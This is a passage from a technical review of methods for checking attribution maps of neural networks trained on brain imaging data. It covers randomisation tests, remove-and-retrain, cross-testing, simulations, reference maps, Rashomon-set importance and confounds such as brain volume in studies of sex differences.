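Researchers could apply BrainNetX to untrained versions of STpGCN and the MLP-Mixer from the 23-task comparison. If the visual network ranked first in untrained Mixers, its top rank in the trained Mixer would be weak evidence that the Mixer had learned to use that network. Untrained models should also show how strongly BrainNetX favours large brain networks.

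Thomas and colleagues ran both tests on their fMRI networks. Training on the real labels took 40 passes through the data, while memorising shuffled labels took 2,000. The networks trained on shuffled labels stayed close to chance accuracy on new data, which confirms that they had only memorised the labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy on training data (%) | Accuracy on validation data (%) | Chance (%) |
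|---|---|---|---|
| Heat or rejection | 85.1 | 45.9 | 50 |
| Five movements | 98.7 | 23.5 | 20 |
| Four types of picture | 98.4 | 25.0 | 25 |

Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM were among the best methods in both of these fMRI tests, although they had failed on photographs. A method's performance on photographs is therefore a poor guide to its performance on brain scans.

### Why a pass or a failure can mislead

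The randomization test favours methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, because two independent noise maps have almost nothing in common. Thomas and colleagues measured similarity with mutual information instead, but this is also zero for independent maps, so the same concern applies.

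Binder and colleagues compared weight-randomisation tests with a masking test that replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients in the randomisation tests but much better in the masking test. They concluded that randomisation tests are unsuitable for ranking attribution methods.

A correct map can also fail a randomisation test. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to a region, no weights in the layers above can make the output depend on it, so a correct map gives the region a score of zero both before and after researchers randomise the upper layers. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, which has skip connections, its outputs still correlated with the original ones. The Mixer also has skip connections,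 so randomising one of its layers may change the map less than it would in a graph network without them.

Test results also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one might both highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two photographs, only one of which determined the label. A trained network with an accuracy of about 77% highlighted the relevant photograph, while an untrained network highlighted both. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks.

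If motor cortex has both the strongest fMRI signal and the most information during hand movements, a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The similarity between their maps would not mean that the trained network's map is wrong.

A map can also pass while missing redundant regions. If regions A and B carry the same information and the network uses only A, its map can pass without highlighting B.

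### Chance levels for single regions

In *Reproducibility of importance extraction methods in neural network based fMRI classification* (2018), Gotsopoulos, Saarimäki and colleagues used shuffled labels to test individual voxels instead of whole methods. In their main dataset, 21 people were scanned while watching short film clips that evoked disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or no particular emotion. The researchers trained a simple linear network on the scans 1,000 times with the real labels and 1,000 times with shuffled ones. The shuffled runs showed how important each of the 28,586 voxels could seem by chance.

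They then counted how many of the 1,000 real runs gave a voxel a score above the 1% threshold. Even without any signal, about 280 voxels would pass in a single run, so they used another set of shuffled runs to find out how often the same voxel might pass repeatedly by chance.

This approach would be useful for comparing architectures, because each one gets its own chance level. Suppose a region scores 0.30 in a graph network and 0.20 in a Mixer. With shuffled labels, its score averages 0.28 in the graph network and 0.05 in the Mixer, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both. The region is one standard deviation above chance in the graph network and 7.5 above chance in the Mixer, although from the raw scores alone, the graph network would have seemed to rely on it more.

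A region can exceed such a threshold without carrying information about the task itself. For example, a suppressor region exceeds it if the network has learned to use that region to cancel noise.

### Removing regions and training again

When accuracy falls after masking, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR), which avoids this problem. Researchers rank the inputs by importance, remove the top ones from the training and test data, and train a new network on what remains. The study repeated the training five times for each method and amount removed, because accuracy varies between runs.

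Retraining changes what the test measures. In the earlier example, regions A and B carry the same signal, and the original network uses only A to distinguish faces from houses. The table shows accuracy after three interventions.

| Intervention | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the region in the original network | 50% | 100% |
| Remove the region and train a new network | 100% | 100% |
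| Train a new network on this region alone | 100% | 100% |

Masking correctly shows that the original network uses A and ignores B. Removing A and retraining doesn't appear to hurt performance, because the new network learns to use B instead. This shows only that the other regions can replace the information A carried, so A could still be informative and the map could still be right about the original network.

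Real regions are not perfectly redundant, but the effect can still be large. In the earlier example of ten regions that carry the same signal plus noise, removing nine and retraining lowers explained variance only from 98.9% to 90%. Konukoglu and colleagues' retraining experiments on structural MRI fit this pattern.

Image classifiers show similar behaviour. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For maps from DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, was one of the best methods. InputIBA did slightly worse than Grad-CAM at first, but matched it once the researchers smoothed its maps.

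*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes this preference for smooth maps as a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels tend to have nearly the same colour, so removing a solid patch leaves the new network with less information than removing scattered pixels, whose neighbours remain.

This bias could distort a comparison between a graph network and a Mixer. Graph layers smooth gradient maps over linked regions, so removing the graph network's top regions would remove more of the redundant copies and lower accuracy more, even if the Mixer's map described the Mixer just as well. Smoothing both maps over the same graph before the test would reduce the graph network's advantage.

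### When the mask reveals the answer

*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) also used ROAR, on EEG from autistic and typically developing participants. It averaged the relevance maps for each group and each facial emotion, removed features in order of average relevance, and compared the retrained networks with ones trained after random removal.

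If each trial is masked using a separate map for its emotion, the new network can identify the emotion from the positions of the missing values. It could then do well without using the remaining EEG signal. Using a single mask for all trials would prevent this.

The same risk affects a test that keeps the most important data instead of removing it. Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) called this test *Retain And Retrain* in *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*. They trained a deep network on resting fMRI scans to distinguish healthy people from people with one of three conditions: autism (569 participants in total), schizophrenia (311) or Alzheimer's disease (372). They represented each scan as a table with one time series per component, a group of voxels whose signals vary together, rather than one per atlas region.

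Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues scored each value in each scan's table with integrated gradients or a smoothed version of them, and kept only the top 5%. They used these values to compute the correlations between components, then trained an SVM to diagnose people from the correlations. As a baseline, they did the same with a random 5% of the values. The SVM did significantly better with the top 5% than with the random 5% for all three conditions, even when the deep network had been trained on only 15 people per group.

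This is encouraging evidence that the selected values were informative. It does not directly test a map of regions, though, because the method could select different components at different moments. The random baseline is also at a disadvantage, because estimating the correlation between two components requires time points at which both values are available. If each value has a 5% chance of being kept, both are available at only about one in 400 time points. High-scoring values may cluster at the same moments, which would make the correlations easier to estimate. Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues attribute the better results with larger random samples to better estimates of connectivity.

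The mask could also have revealed the diagnosis. The researchers computed a separate map for each person, including those in the test set, to explain the network's prediction for that person. The top values were more concentrated in time for people with schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease than for healthy people, so an SVM might have learned to recognise the shape of the mask. The researchers found no clear difference of this kind for autism, so this explanation is less likely there.

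Shifting each person's mask in time by a random amount could serve as a control for both problems. The shifted mask would keep its shape but select different data. If the SVM did equally well with the shifted masks, its success would not depend on which moments the network had highlighted.

Keeping regions has an advantage over removing them when the data contain suppressors. In the earlier example, region 2 measures only noise, but removing it and retraining the model halves the explained variance, so it seems important. A new model trained on region 2 alone explains none of the variance. Training a model on a single region is therefore the better way to find out whether that region itself carries information about the task.

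### Giving one model's regions to another

If the Mixer's regions contain real information about a task, other models should be able to use them, so Ye and colleagues gave the regions from each model to an SVM. But an SVM can do badly even when the regions are informative. In the earlier example of two regions whose match or mismatch determines the label, a linear SVM cannot do better than chance, while a deep network can classify every case correctly.

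Cross-testing uses the original networks to test each other's attribution maps, rather than using a separate model. Jiang, Khorram and Li used it to compare transformers and convolutional networks on images. Parts of an input are kept or hidden according to one network's map, and a different network classifies the result. For brain scans, one could keep only the Mixer's top 40 regions and measure how well the graph network recognises the task from them, then do the reverse. The accuracies in the table are made up to show how to interpret such a test.

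| Source of the 40 regions | Accuracy of the graph network (%) | Accuracy of the Mixer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 70 | 45 |
| Mixer | 65 | 72 |
| Random selection | 30 | 30 |

The graph network does almost as well with the Mixer's regions as with its own. This suggests that the Mixer's regions contain information the graph network can use, even if its own map hardly highlights them. The Mixer, however, does much worse with the graph network's regions. Comparing the two maps would not reveal this asymmetry.

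Cross-testing without retraining still gives both networks unfamiliar inputs, so researchers should repeat the test with networks retrained on the selected regions. A cross-test would also be uninformative for a network like Jain and colleagues' ResNet, whose own map did no better than a random one in a masking test. Researchers should therefore check that each network does better with its own top regions than with random ones.

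GraphCorr, an add-on that supplies other networks with time-varying functional connectivity, is an example of more limited transfer. In an early analysis, its developers trained a graph network to predict people's sex from resting scans. They selected the time window with the highest attribution scores and, within it, the five time points with the strongest signals. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict sex from the regions' signals at those points.

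The logistic regression received signals from all regions, so this check transferred a choice of time points but not of regions. The developers used it to find out whether higher or lower activity in a region indicated a given sex. They reported the regression weights but no accuracy, so it is unclear whether the selected time points were informative. They also interpreted a positive weight as higher activity in women, which is unsafe because the region could be a suppressor. The published study, *Plug-In Graph Neural Network to Boost Temporal Sensitivity in fMRI Analysis* (Sivgin et al., 2024), replaced the logistic regression with a comparison to published research.

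A fair transfer test between two architectures needs several controls:

- **Equal numbers of distinct regions.** Researchers should go down each model's ranking until every model has supplied, for example, 40 different regions.
- **Random sets of the same size.** If a model's regions do better than all of 99 random sets, the p-value is 0.01. Some random sets should consist of neighbouring regions, because 40 scattered regions usually carry more independent information than 40 neighbours.
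- **No exclusions that favour one model.** If there is a good reason to exclude an area, researchers can report results both with and without it.
- **The same task throughout.** The classifier should separate the same tasks as the models that supplied the regions.
- **Rankings from the training data only.** Researchers should not use people from the test set to choose the regions.

### Simulated signals with known sources

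Researchers can also create data for which they know the correct map. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) compared explanation methods on simulated EEG in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*. Gotsopoulos and colleagues started with real fMRI scans. They removed any consistent signal by randomly rearranging the voxels and shuffling the scans between the five emotion categories, then added a weak artificial pattern to selected voxels for each category.

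In one scenario, the pattern covered a fifth of all voxels for one category and only a hundredth for another. Two other categories shared a single pattern. The network still recognised both better than chance, because it could distinguish them from the other three categories. A map for one of them can therefore be correct without showing anything that distinguishes the two. The Mixer's identical lists for six of the eight working-memory conditions might have a similar explanation, if the highlighted areas mainly separate those conditions from other tasks.

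The simulations also showed that the choice of attribution method matters even for a linear network. Gotsopoulos and colleagues compared the network's raw weights with three other methods, including masking and layer-wise relevance propagation. The raw weights marked too many voxels outside the planted patterns as important.

Rearranging the voxels destroyed most of the correlations between neighbours, so the simulated scans had little of the natural redundancy or shared noise that makes real scans harder. The simulations also left out differences in anatomy between people and in signal quality between brain areas. A method that works on these data could therefore still fail on real scans.

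Faber and colleagues warned of another problem with planted answers. A graph network may solve the task without the planted feature. If researchers plant the same signal in ten regions and a network learns to use only five, a map of those five will describe the network perfectly but appear to miss half of the planted regions.

A network might also use an unintended side effect of the simulation. Gotsopoulos and colleagues created their patterns by adding noise with a slightly positive average, so scans vary more in a category with noise added to a fifth of the voxels than in one with noise added to a hundredth. Their linear network could not learn to recognise this overall variability, but a nonlinear one, such as a graph network or a Mixer, might do so without learning where the pattern is.

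Simulations are useful for checking for such problems because researchers can generate the same scan again without the planted signal. If the network's accuracy on these scans stays above chance, it is using something other than that signal. Researchers can also remove the signal from one region at a time to measure how much the network relies on each region, without giving it unnatural inputs.

Researchers could compare architectures by planting signals in real resting scans, which would preserve the natural correlations between regions. One set of scans could contain a signal that linked regions share, and another a difference between two linked regions. If graph mixing works as the linear examples suggest, a graph network should spread credit across the regions that share the signal and have trouble with the difference. The Mixer should be less affected by the links. This would test the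 proposed explanation for the 23-task maps more directly than real data alone can.

### Activation statistics as a reference

Most brain mapping studies test one voxel or region at a time for a difference in activity between conditions. The resulting map of activation statistics is a natural reference for a network's attribution map, and Thomas and colleagues recommend always comparing the two. But the maps can differ even when both are correct.

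A network can combine many differences that are too small to detect individually. In Gotsopoulos and colleagues' simulation, some categories had a pattern that raised the average signal by 0.05 in each of about 2,860 voxels, a tenth of the total. If the noise in each voxel has a standard deviation of 1, a t-test on one of these voxels across the 2,100 scans would typically give a t-value of about 0.9, far from significant. But if the noise is independent between voxels, the sum over the whole pattern differs by 2.7 standard deviations, which would be enough to tell correctly about 91% of the time whether a single scan contains the pattern.

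Gotsopoulos and colleagues also found voxels in real scans whose signals differed little between emotions, with t-values between −1 and 1, but which were important in more than half of the training runs. They suggest that complex interactions between voxels explain this. However, their network had no hidden layers, so it could only add up the voxels' weighted signals and could not learn interactions. Small effects that add up, or voxels that cancel noise, are more likely explanations. All runs used the same people, so the same voxels might not be important in a new group.

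Strongly active regions may also be missing from an attribution map because the network needs only some of them, as Thomas and colleagues suggest. Another possible reason is that a region is active in every condition the network has to distinguish. For example, frontal and parietal regions may be much more active during all eight working-memory conditions than at rest, but this would not help a classifier separate faces from places.

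Whether a mismatch between a network's map and the activation statistics is a problem depends on what the map is meant to show. The statistics directly show which regions the task activates, so a network adds little for that purpose. They are the wrong standard for a map meant to show where the network finds its information.

### Published research as a reference

A meta-analysis such as Neurosynth depends less on any one group of participants than activation statistics from a single dataset do. But most of the studies behind it tested one voxel at a time, so a Neurosynth map is likely to miss the weak, distributed patterns that a deep network might find.

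Sivgin and colleagues used Neurosynth to judge whether GraphCorr improved the maps of a graph network. For the prediction of sex and for a movement task, they concluded that the maps with GraphCorr were closer to the published findings. They compared the maps only in regions among the top 15% in Neurosynth, which is 60 of the 400 regions in the larger of their two atlases. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the regions where a map could have false positives.

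The two analyses of GraphCorr also show how flexible earlier findings can be as a reference for judging a map. Both used the same graph network to predict sex from resting scans in the Human Connectome Project. In the early analysis, the developers cited research that pointed to the sensorimotor, default mode and visual networks. In the published study, they cited research that pointed to the attention, default mode and control networks. Both times, they concluded that GraphCorr had brought the map closer to the literature. So much has been published about the brain that researchers can find support for many different maps.

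Adebayo and colleagues warn of the same danger with images. People may mistake an edge detector's output for a good explanation because it highlights the object they expect, even though that output does not depend on any model.

Choosing a model because its map matches known anatomy is circular if the aim is to discover something new. This criterion penalizes a model for finding a previously unknown region but not for missing it. The chosen map will then seem to confirm the literature because the researchers selected it for matching what was already known.

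Choosing the best match from several maps can also make unrelated maps look similar. In the earlier example of smooth maps with 36 independent blocks, the correlation between unrelated maps has a standard deviation of 0.17. If researchers compare ten unrelated maps with a reference and report only the highest correlation, they can expect it to be about 0.26.

Reference maps are useful for checking a method on a task with a well-known answer before using it on an unfamiliar one. For example, a map for hand movement should normally include motor cortex, and a map that doesn't should be examined further. It may still be correct, because the network may have used brain responses to visual cues instead, which would be an important finding about the network.

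Gotsopoulos and colleagues' emotion maps show why such surprises can be worth taking seriously. The maps included regions known for their role in emotion, such as the amygdala and insula, but also large visual areas. The researchers took this as a sign that the network was partly classifying what the film clips looked like. They might have missed this problem with the experiment if they had preferred a model whose map left out visual areas because it fitted the literature on emotion better.

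### Matching the test to the question

Activation statistics come closest to showing what the brain does during a task. When researchers control the task, a reliable difference in a region's activity shows that the task affects that region, directly or through other regions. It doesn't show that the brain needs the region for the task. To test that, researchers would have to intervene in the region itself, for example with magnetic stimulation.

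| Test | Question | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | What the model uses | The map depends on what the network learned |
| Shuffled labels | What the model uses | The map depends on the relationship between scans and labels |
| Masking without retraining | What the model uses | The trained network relies on the regions |
| Cross-testing without retraining | What the model uses | Another trained network can also use the regions |
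| Remove and retrain | What the data hold | The regions carry information that the others cannot fully replace |
| Keep and retrain | What the data hold | The regions carry information that a new model can use |
| Simulated signals | What the data hold, when researchers planted the answer | The model and the attribution method can find this kind of signal |
| Activation statistics | What the brain does, in part | The task changes activity in the region |
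| Meta-analysis | What the brain does, in part | Studies of similar tasks often report the region |

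## Combining maps from many models

Researchers can train many networks and average their maps, report the range of scores a region gets across all accurate models, or estimate how much accuracy any model would lose without the region. These summaries measure different things, and they can differ sharply when regions are redundant.

### Averaging over training runs

In *Fine Temporal Brain Network Structure Modularizes and Localizes Differently*, Lewis, Miller and colleagues (2022) studied sex differences in resting fMRI scans of 8,216 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained 300 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that the networks' maps were "rarely stable". For each scan, they averaged the 300 maps and then selected the individual map closest to the average, giving more weight to networks that had classified the scan well.

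Averaging removes most of the randomness. If the deviations between seeds are independent, the average of 300 maps has about 17 times less random error than a single map. But selecting one real map can bring the randomness back. Suppose half of the networks use only region A and half use only the redundant region B. The average map is (0.5, 0.5), and the individual maps, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are equally far from it. Whichever map the procedure selects will leave out one of the regions.

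Lewis and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which 150 of the 6,000 values in each sample were relevant. With their method, an average of 33% of a map's total score fell on those values, compared with 15% for an existing network design and 2.5% for a map with equal scores everywhere. This test compared two designs, so it doesn't show how much the 300 training runs helped.

Ryali and colleagues (2024) also looked for sex differences, in about 1,500 young adults. According to Dolan's *Breakthrough AI model distinguishes male and female brains with over 90% accuracy* (2024), they used integrated gradients and a consensus analysis to find regions that stood out repeatedly across scanning sessions and independent groups of people. Kara-Yakoubian's *AI uncovers significant differences between male and female brains, study reveals* (2024) gives the neural networks' accuracy as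 90.2% to 91.2%. The default mode network, striatum and limbic network differed consistently between the sexes, with effect sizes above 1.5.

Other studies of sex differences emphasise partly different networks. *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth* trained 100 linear classifiers on random halves of its participants, and the frontoparietal, ventral attention and default mode networks contributed most. *Brain functional connectivity, but not neuroanatomy, captures the interrelationship*, another study of young people, found the most pronounced differences in visual networks. The two studies used different participants and inputs as well as different models, so the models may not explain why the results differ. Still, a map that is very stable within one study may not match the map from another.

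Averaging maps from one architecture also leaves that architecture's bias in place, because every training run shares it. In the earlier example of a chain of three regions, the graph model with a weight penalty has a single best solution, so 300 fully trained runs would all give the same wrong map.

Averaging maps from several architectures can reduce the bias if the architectures' biases differ. It makes sense to average within each architecture first, because otherwise a set with two graph networks and one Mixer would count the graph networks' shared bias twice.

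*Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* used a stricter rule for structural MRI. It listed the 30 most influential brain measures for each of seven models in each of three cohorts, and kept only those on every list. Cortical thickness at the temporal pole was the most consistent. A measure that passes is unlikely to depend on one model, but the rule can easily miss important measures. If a measure has a 90% chance of appearing on each of the 21 lists, and the lists are independent, it has only an 11% chance of appearing on all of them. Redundant measures are especially likely to drop out, because different models can rank different ones highly.

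### The range across good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting the lowest and highest importance that a variable has in any good model. They called this range model class reliance. To measure how much one model relies on region j, they give each scan the region's signal from another random scan and compare the model's loss before and after:

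$$\mathrm{MR}_j(f) = L_{\text{switched}}(f) - L_{\text{original}}(f)$$

They mainly use the ratio of the two losses, but the difference also works for a model that makes no errors. The range over the Rashomon set R is then

$$\Big[\min_{f \in R} \mathrm{MR}_j(f),\; \max_{f \in R} \mathrm{MR}_j(f)\Big]$$

If the lower end of a region's importance range is high, every good model relies heavily on that region. Researchers can drop the region with little loss in performance if the upper end is low. R, the set of good models, can include different types of model, such as a graph network and a Mixer.

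The table shows how much switching increases the squared error of four perfect models of the identical regions A and B, if their signal has a variance of 1.

| Weights on A and B | Switch A | Switch B | Switch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and −2 | 18 | 8 | 2 |

If the weights can't be negative, each region's importance ranges from 0 (none) to 2 (full). The pair's importance is always 2, because every good model needs at least one of the two regions. If the weights can be negative, a single region's importance has no upper limit, so its range depends on which models the researcher allows.

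Fisher and colleagues showed how to compute the range for linear and kernel models, but left neural networks as an open problem. Training networks from many random seeds is a poor substitute for computing the range. In the two-region model, gradient descent never changes the difference between the two weights. If the starting weights are random with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 95% of runs end with a weight on region A between 0.36 and 0.64. Hundreds of runs would suggest that every good model uses both regions, although a model with all its weight on either region would predict just as well.

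Training a network without the region is a direct check on the lower end. If the network is still accurate enough to belong to the Rashomon set, at least one good model doesn't use the region, so the lower end can't be above zero. For the 23-task comparison, one could retrain the Mixer without data from the visual network. If its accuracy stayed near 90%, the Mixer would not need visual areas, even if the original Mixer used them.

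### A distribution instead of a range

The range of a variable's importance across good models can change a lot with small changes in the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a simulated dataset of 124 observations 500 times and found all the good decision trees for each version. Some versions had only ten good trees, and others had more than 10,000. One variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one version, which suggests that good models can do without it, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that they all depend on it.

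Donnelly and colleagues therefore replaced the range with a distribution. For each resampled dataset b, they find the set of good models R_b and calculate the share in which variable j has an importance φ_j of at most k. They then average this share over the datasets:

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = E_b\left[\frac{\big|\{f \in R_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}\big|}{|R_b|}\right]$$

In four simulations, intervals based on this distribution contained the variables' true importance about 95% of the time. When the data were noisy, intervals from independent datasets had a median overlap of 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that didn't use resampling.

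The distribution can also show more than the range. Donnelly and colleagues looked for genes that predict how active HIV is in infected cells. One gene had an importance above zero in an average of 78% of the good models, but its range included zero in 96% of the resampled datasets, so it would have been hard to tell from the range alone whether the gene mattered.

When regions A and B have identical data, the distribution of their importance across models depends heavily on the class of models. If the weight on A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, half of the models give A an importance of at most 0.5, and the average is 0.67. If each model can use only one region, half of the models give A an importance of 0 and half give it 2, for an average of 1. More resampling would not show which distribution is right, because A and B are identical in every resampled dataset. For both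 classes of models, A also has the same distribution as B, so the separate distributions don't show that A matters most in the models where B matters least.

Donnelly and colleagues proved that the distribution recovers a variable's true importance if models with the right pattern of losses also have the right pattern of importance. Two identical regions, A and B, violate this assumption. If the target depends only on A, a model that uses only B has the same loss but gives A no importance.

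The method requires the full set of good models. When the paper appeared, researchers could compute this set only for decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models. For a graph network or a Mixer, one could instead train the model with several random seeds on each resampled group of participants. This would capture variation between people as well as between runs, but would still miss good models that training rarely finds.

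### Importance without a particular model

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, defined importance as a property of the data. If V is a measure of predictive performance, such as accuracy or explained variance, the importance of a set of regions S is

$$\psi_S = V(\text{best model with all regions}) - V(\text{best model without } S)$$

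Under this definition, regions A and B each have an importance of zero, because the best model can replace either one with the other. If both regions are removed, the best model explains none of the variance, so the pair has an importance of 1. A map of the importance of single regions would be blank even though the pair contains all the information.

Regions don't have to be identical for this to happen. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) gives a formula for a linear model with two inputs, each with variance σ². If they correlate at ρ and the first has weight β₁, its importance, measured as the increase in squared error without it, is

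$$\beta_1^2\,(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the input keeps 19% of the importance it would have without the correlation, and at 0.99 it keeps 2%. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (Chamma, Thirion and Engemann, 2023) argues that such correlations make scores for single variables unreliable in large datasets, and recommends scoring groups of variables instead. The groups can come from a clustering algorithm or from prior knowledge, such as an atlas of brain networks.

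Leaving even one redundant region out of the group can make the rest look unimportant. The table uses the earlier example of ten regions that carry the same signal plus independent noise.

| Regions removed | Loss of explained variance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 98.9 |

*Feature Importance* (2023) suggests a way to find such groups. Researchers start with one variable, add the variable that correlates most strongly with the group, recompute the group's importance, and repeat. A sudden jump in importance, like the one between nine and ten regions in the table, shows that the group now includes every good substitute.

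Grouping doesn't solve the problem of suppressors. A region whose signal is only noise still has positive importance if the best model needs it to cancel noise in another region.

In practice, nobody has the best possible model, so researchers train flexible models with and without the regions and compare their performance on new data to estimate the regions' importance. Williamson and colleagues provide confidence intervals for this estimate and a separate test of whether the importance is zero. But the estimate depends on the models if they are far from the best possible ones. If a graph network can't use the contrast between two linked regions, it will underestimate their importance, while a Mixer trained on the same scans might not.

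Scoring 360 regions individually requires training 361 models, while scoring 17 brain networks requires 18. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* reduces the computation by starting from the full model and training it briefly without the variable being scored. In its simulations, this method remained accurate for highly correlated inputs, whereas removing a variable without retraining tended to overestimate its importance.

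### From single connections to brain networks

Group scores can also be more stable than individual ones. Suppose each functional connection's weight has a reliability of 0.1. If the 100 connections between two brain networks all have the same true weight and independent errors, their average has a reliability of 0.92. But if the true weights are unrelated, averaging shrinks the signal as much as the noise, and the reliability stays at 0.1.

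Li, Segel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, tested how stable such summaries are by predicting age from 55,278 connections. They used resting scans of 965 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, recorded on two days. For each pair of brain networks, they counted the connections with unusually strong weights and tested whether there were more than expected by chance. They estimated the chance level by refitting the models 1,000 times with shuffled ages.

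The table shows how well the significant network pairs matched between the two days. A score of 1 means the pairs were identical, and 0 means they matched no better than chance.

| Score for each connection | Match between days |
|---|---|
| Correlation with age | 0.76 |
| Model weight, using 1,000 preselected connections | 0.64 |
| Model weight, using all connections | 0.81 |
| Activation pattern, using all connections | 0.64 |

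These numbers are much higher than the reliability of single connections that Tian and Zalesky found in the same project, which stayed below 0.4 for cognition. But the gap probably exaggerates the benefit of grouping, because Li and colleagues compared two scans of the same people, while Tian and Zalesky compared models trained on different people. The two studies also used different measures of reliability, and age may be easier to predict than cognition.

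The most stable summary may not have been the most informative. Raw model weights highlighted links among the dorsal attention, frontoparietal and default mode networks. Correlations with age and activation patterns instead highlighted links between the visual network and the auditory and cingulo-opercular networks. Strong raw weights clustered in similar places even when the ages were shuffled, so some of the pattern came from correlations among the connections. The comparison with shuffled data is meant to correct for this.

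Network summaries lose detail. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) points out that grouping controls errors only at the group level. Researchers can't tell from a significant result for the visual network which visual region matters. Averaging can also hide a contrast entirely. If a decoder distinguishes faces from places by subtracting one visual region's activity from another's, the weights are +1 and −1, and their average is zero. Scoring the group by removing it and retraining the decoder would avoid this cancellation, but would still not reveal which region responds to faces.

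### When the models share an error

Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, such as a reliance on head motion. Total brain volume may be another source of shared error in the research on sex differences. Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable*, criticised Ryali and colleagues for not examining it. Volume differs between men and women on average and affects functional connectivity, so every network could have used it. Lockhart and colleagues add that the networks misclassified 18% of people in data from outside the training sample. Ryali and colleagues checked head movement, artefact removal and the choice of atlas, according to Dolan, but these checks wouldn't rule out an effect of brain volume.

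More recent evidence suggests that volume does not fully explain sex differences in fMRI. *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior* (Liu, Mahony and colleagues, 2026) found that sex differences in activation did not line up with differences in brain volume among 978 people performing seven tasks. But Ryali and colleagues used resting scans rather than tasks. The most direct test would be to match men and women on brain volume, retrain the networks and see whether the same regions stand out. *Deep learning for sex classification in resting-state and task functional brain networks* (Leming and Suckling, 2021) introduced an algorithm that balances several confounds at once, which could help with such a test.

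*Feature Attribution-Based Explanation Comparison of Magnetoencephalography Decoding Models* found that features several models agreed on raised the accuracy of weaker models by up to 4.37%. Such an improvement would not rule out a shared confound, because a confound present in both the training and test data would also raise accuracy.

Disagreement between models can help expose a confound, and averaging their maps may hide that disagreement. For right-hand movement, STpGCN highlighted motor areas and the Mixer highlighted visual areas. Suppose STpGCN scored motor areas 0.8 and visual areas 0.1, and the Mixer scored them 0.1 and 0.8. Both areas would average 0.45, the same as an area that scored 0.45 in both models. Reporting each architecture's score next to the average would keep the difference visible.

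Researchers could then look for the cause of the disagreement. If the Mixer relied on responses to the visual cue that told people which hand to move, it should do worse on scans with a spoken cue, while a graph network that relied on motor areas should do about as well as before. If both models had used the visual cue, their maps would have agreed, and researchers might never have thought to run this test.
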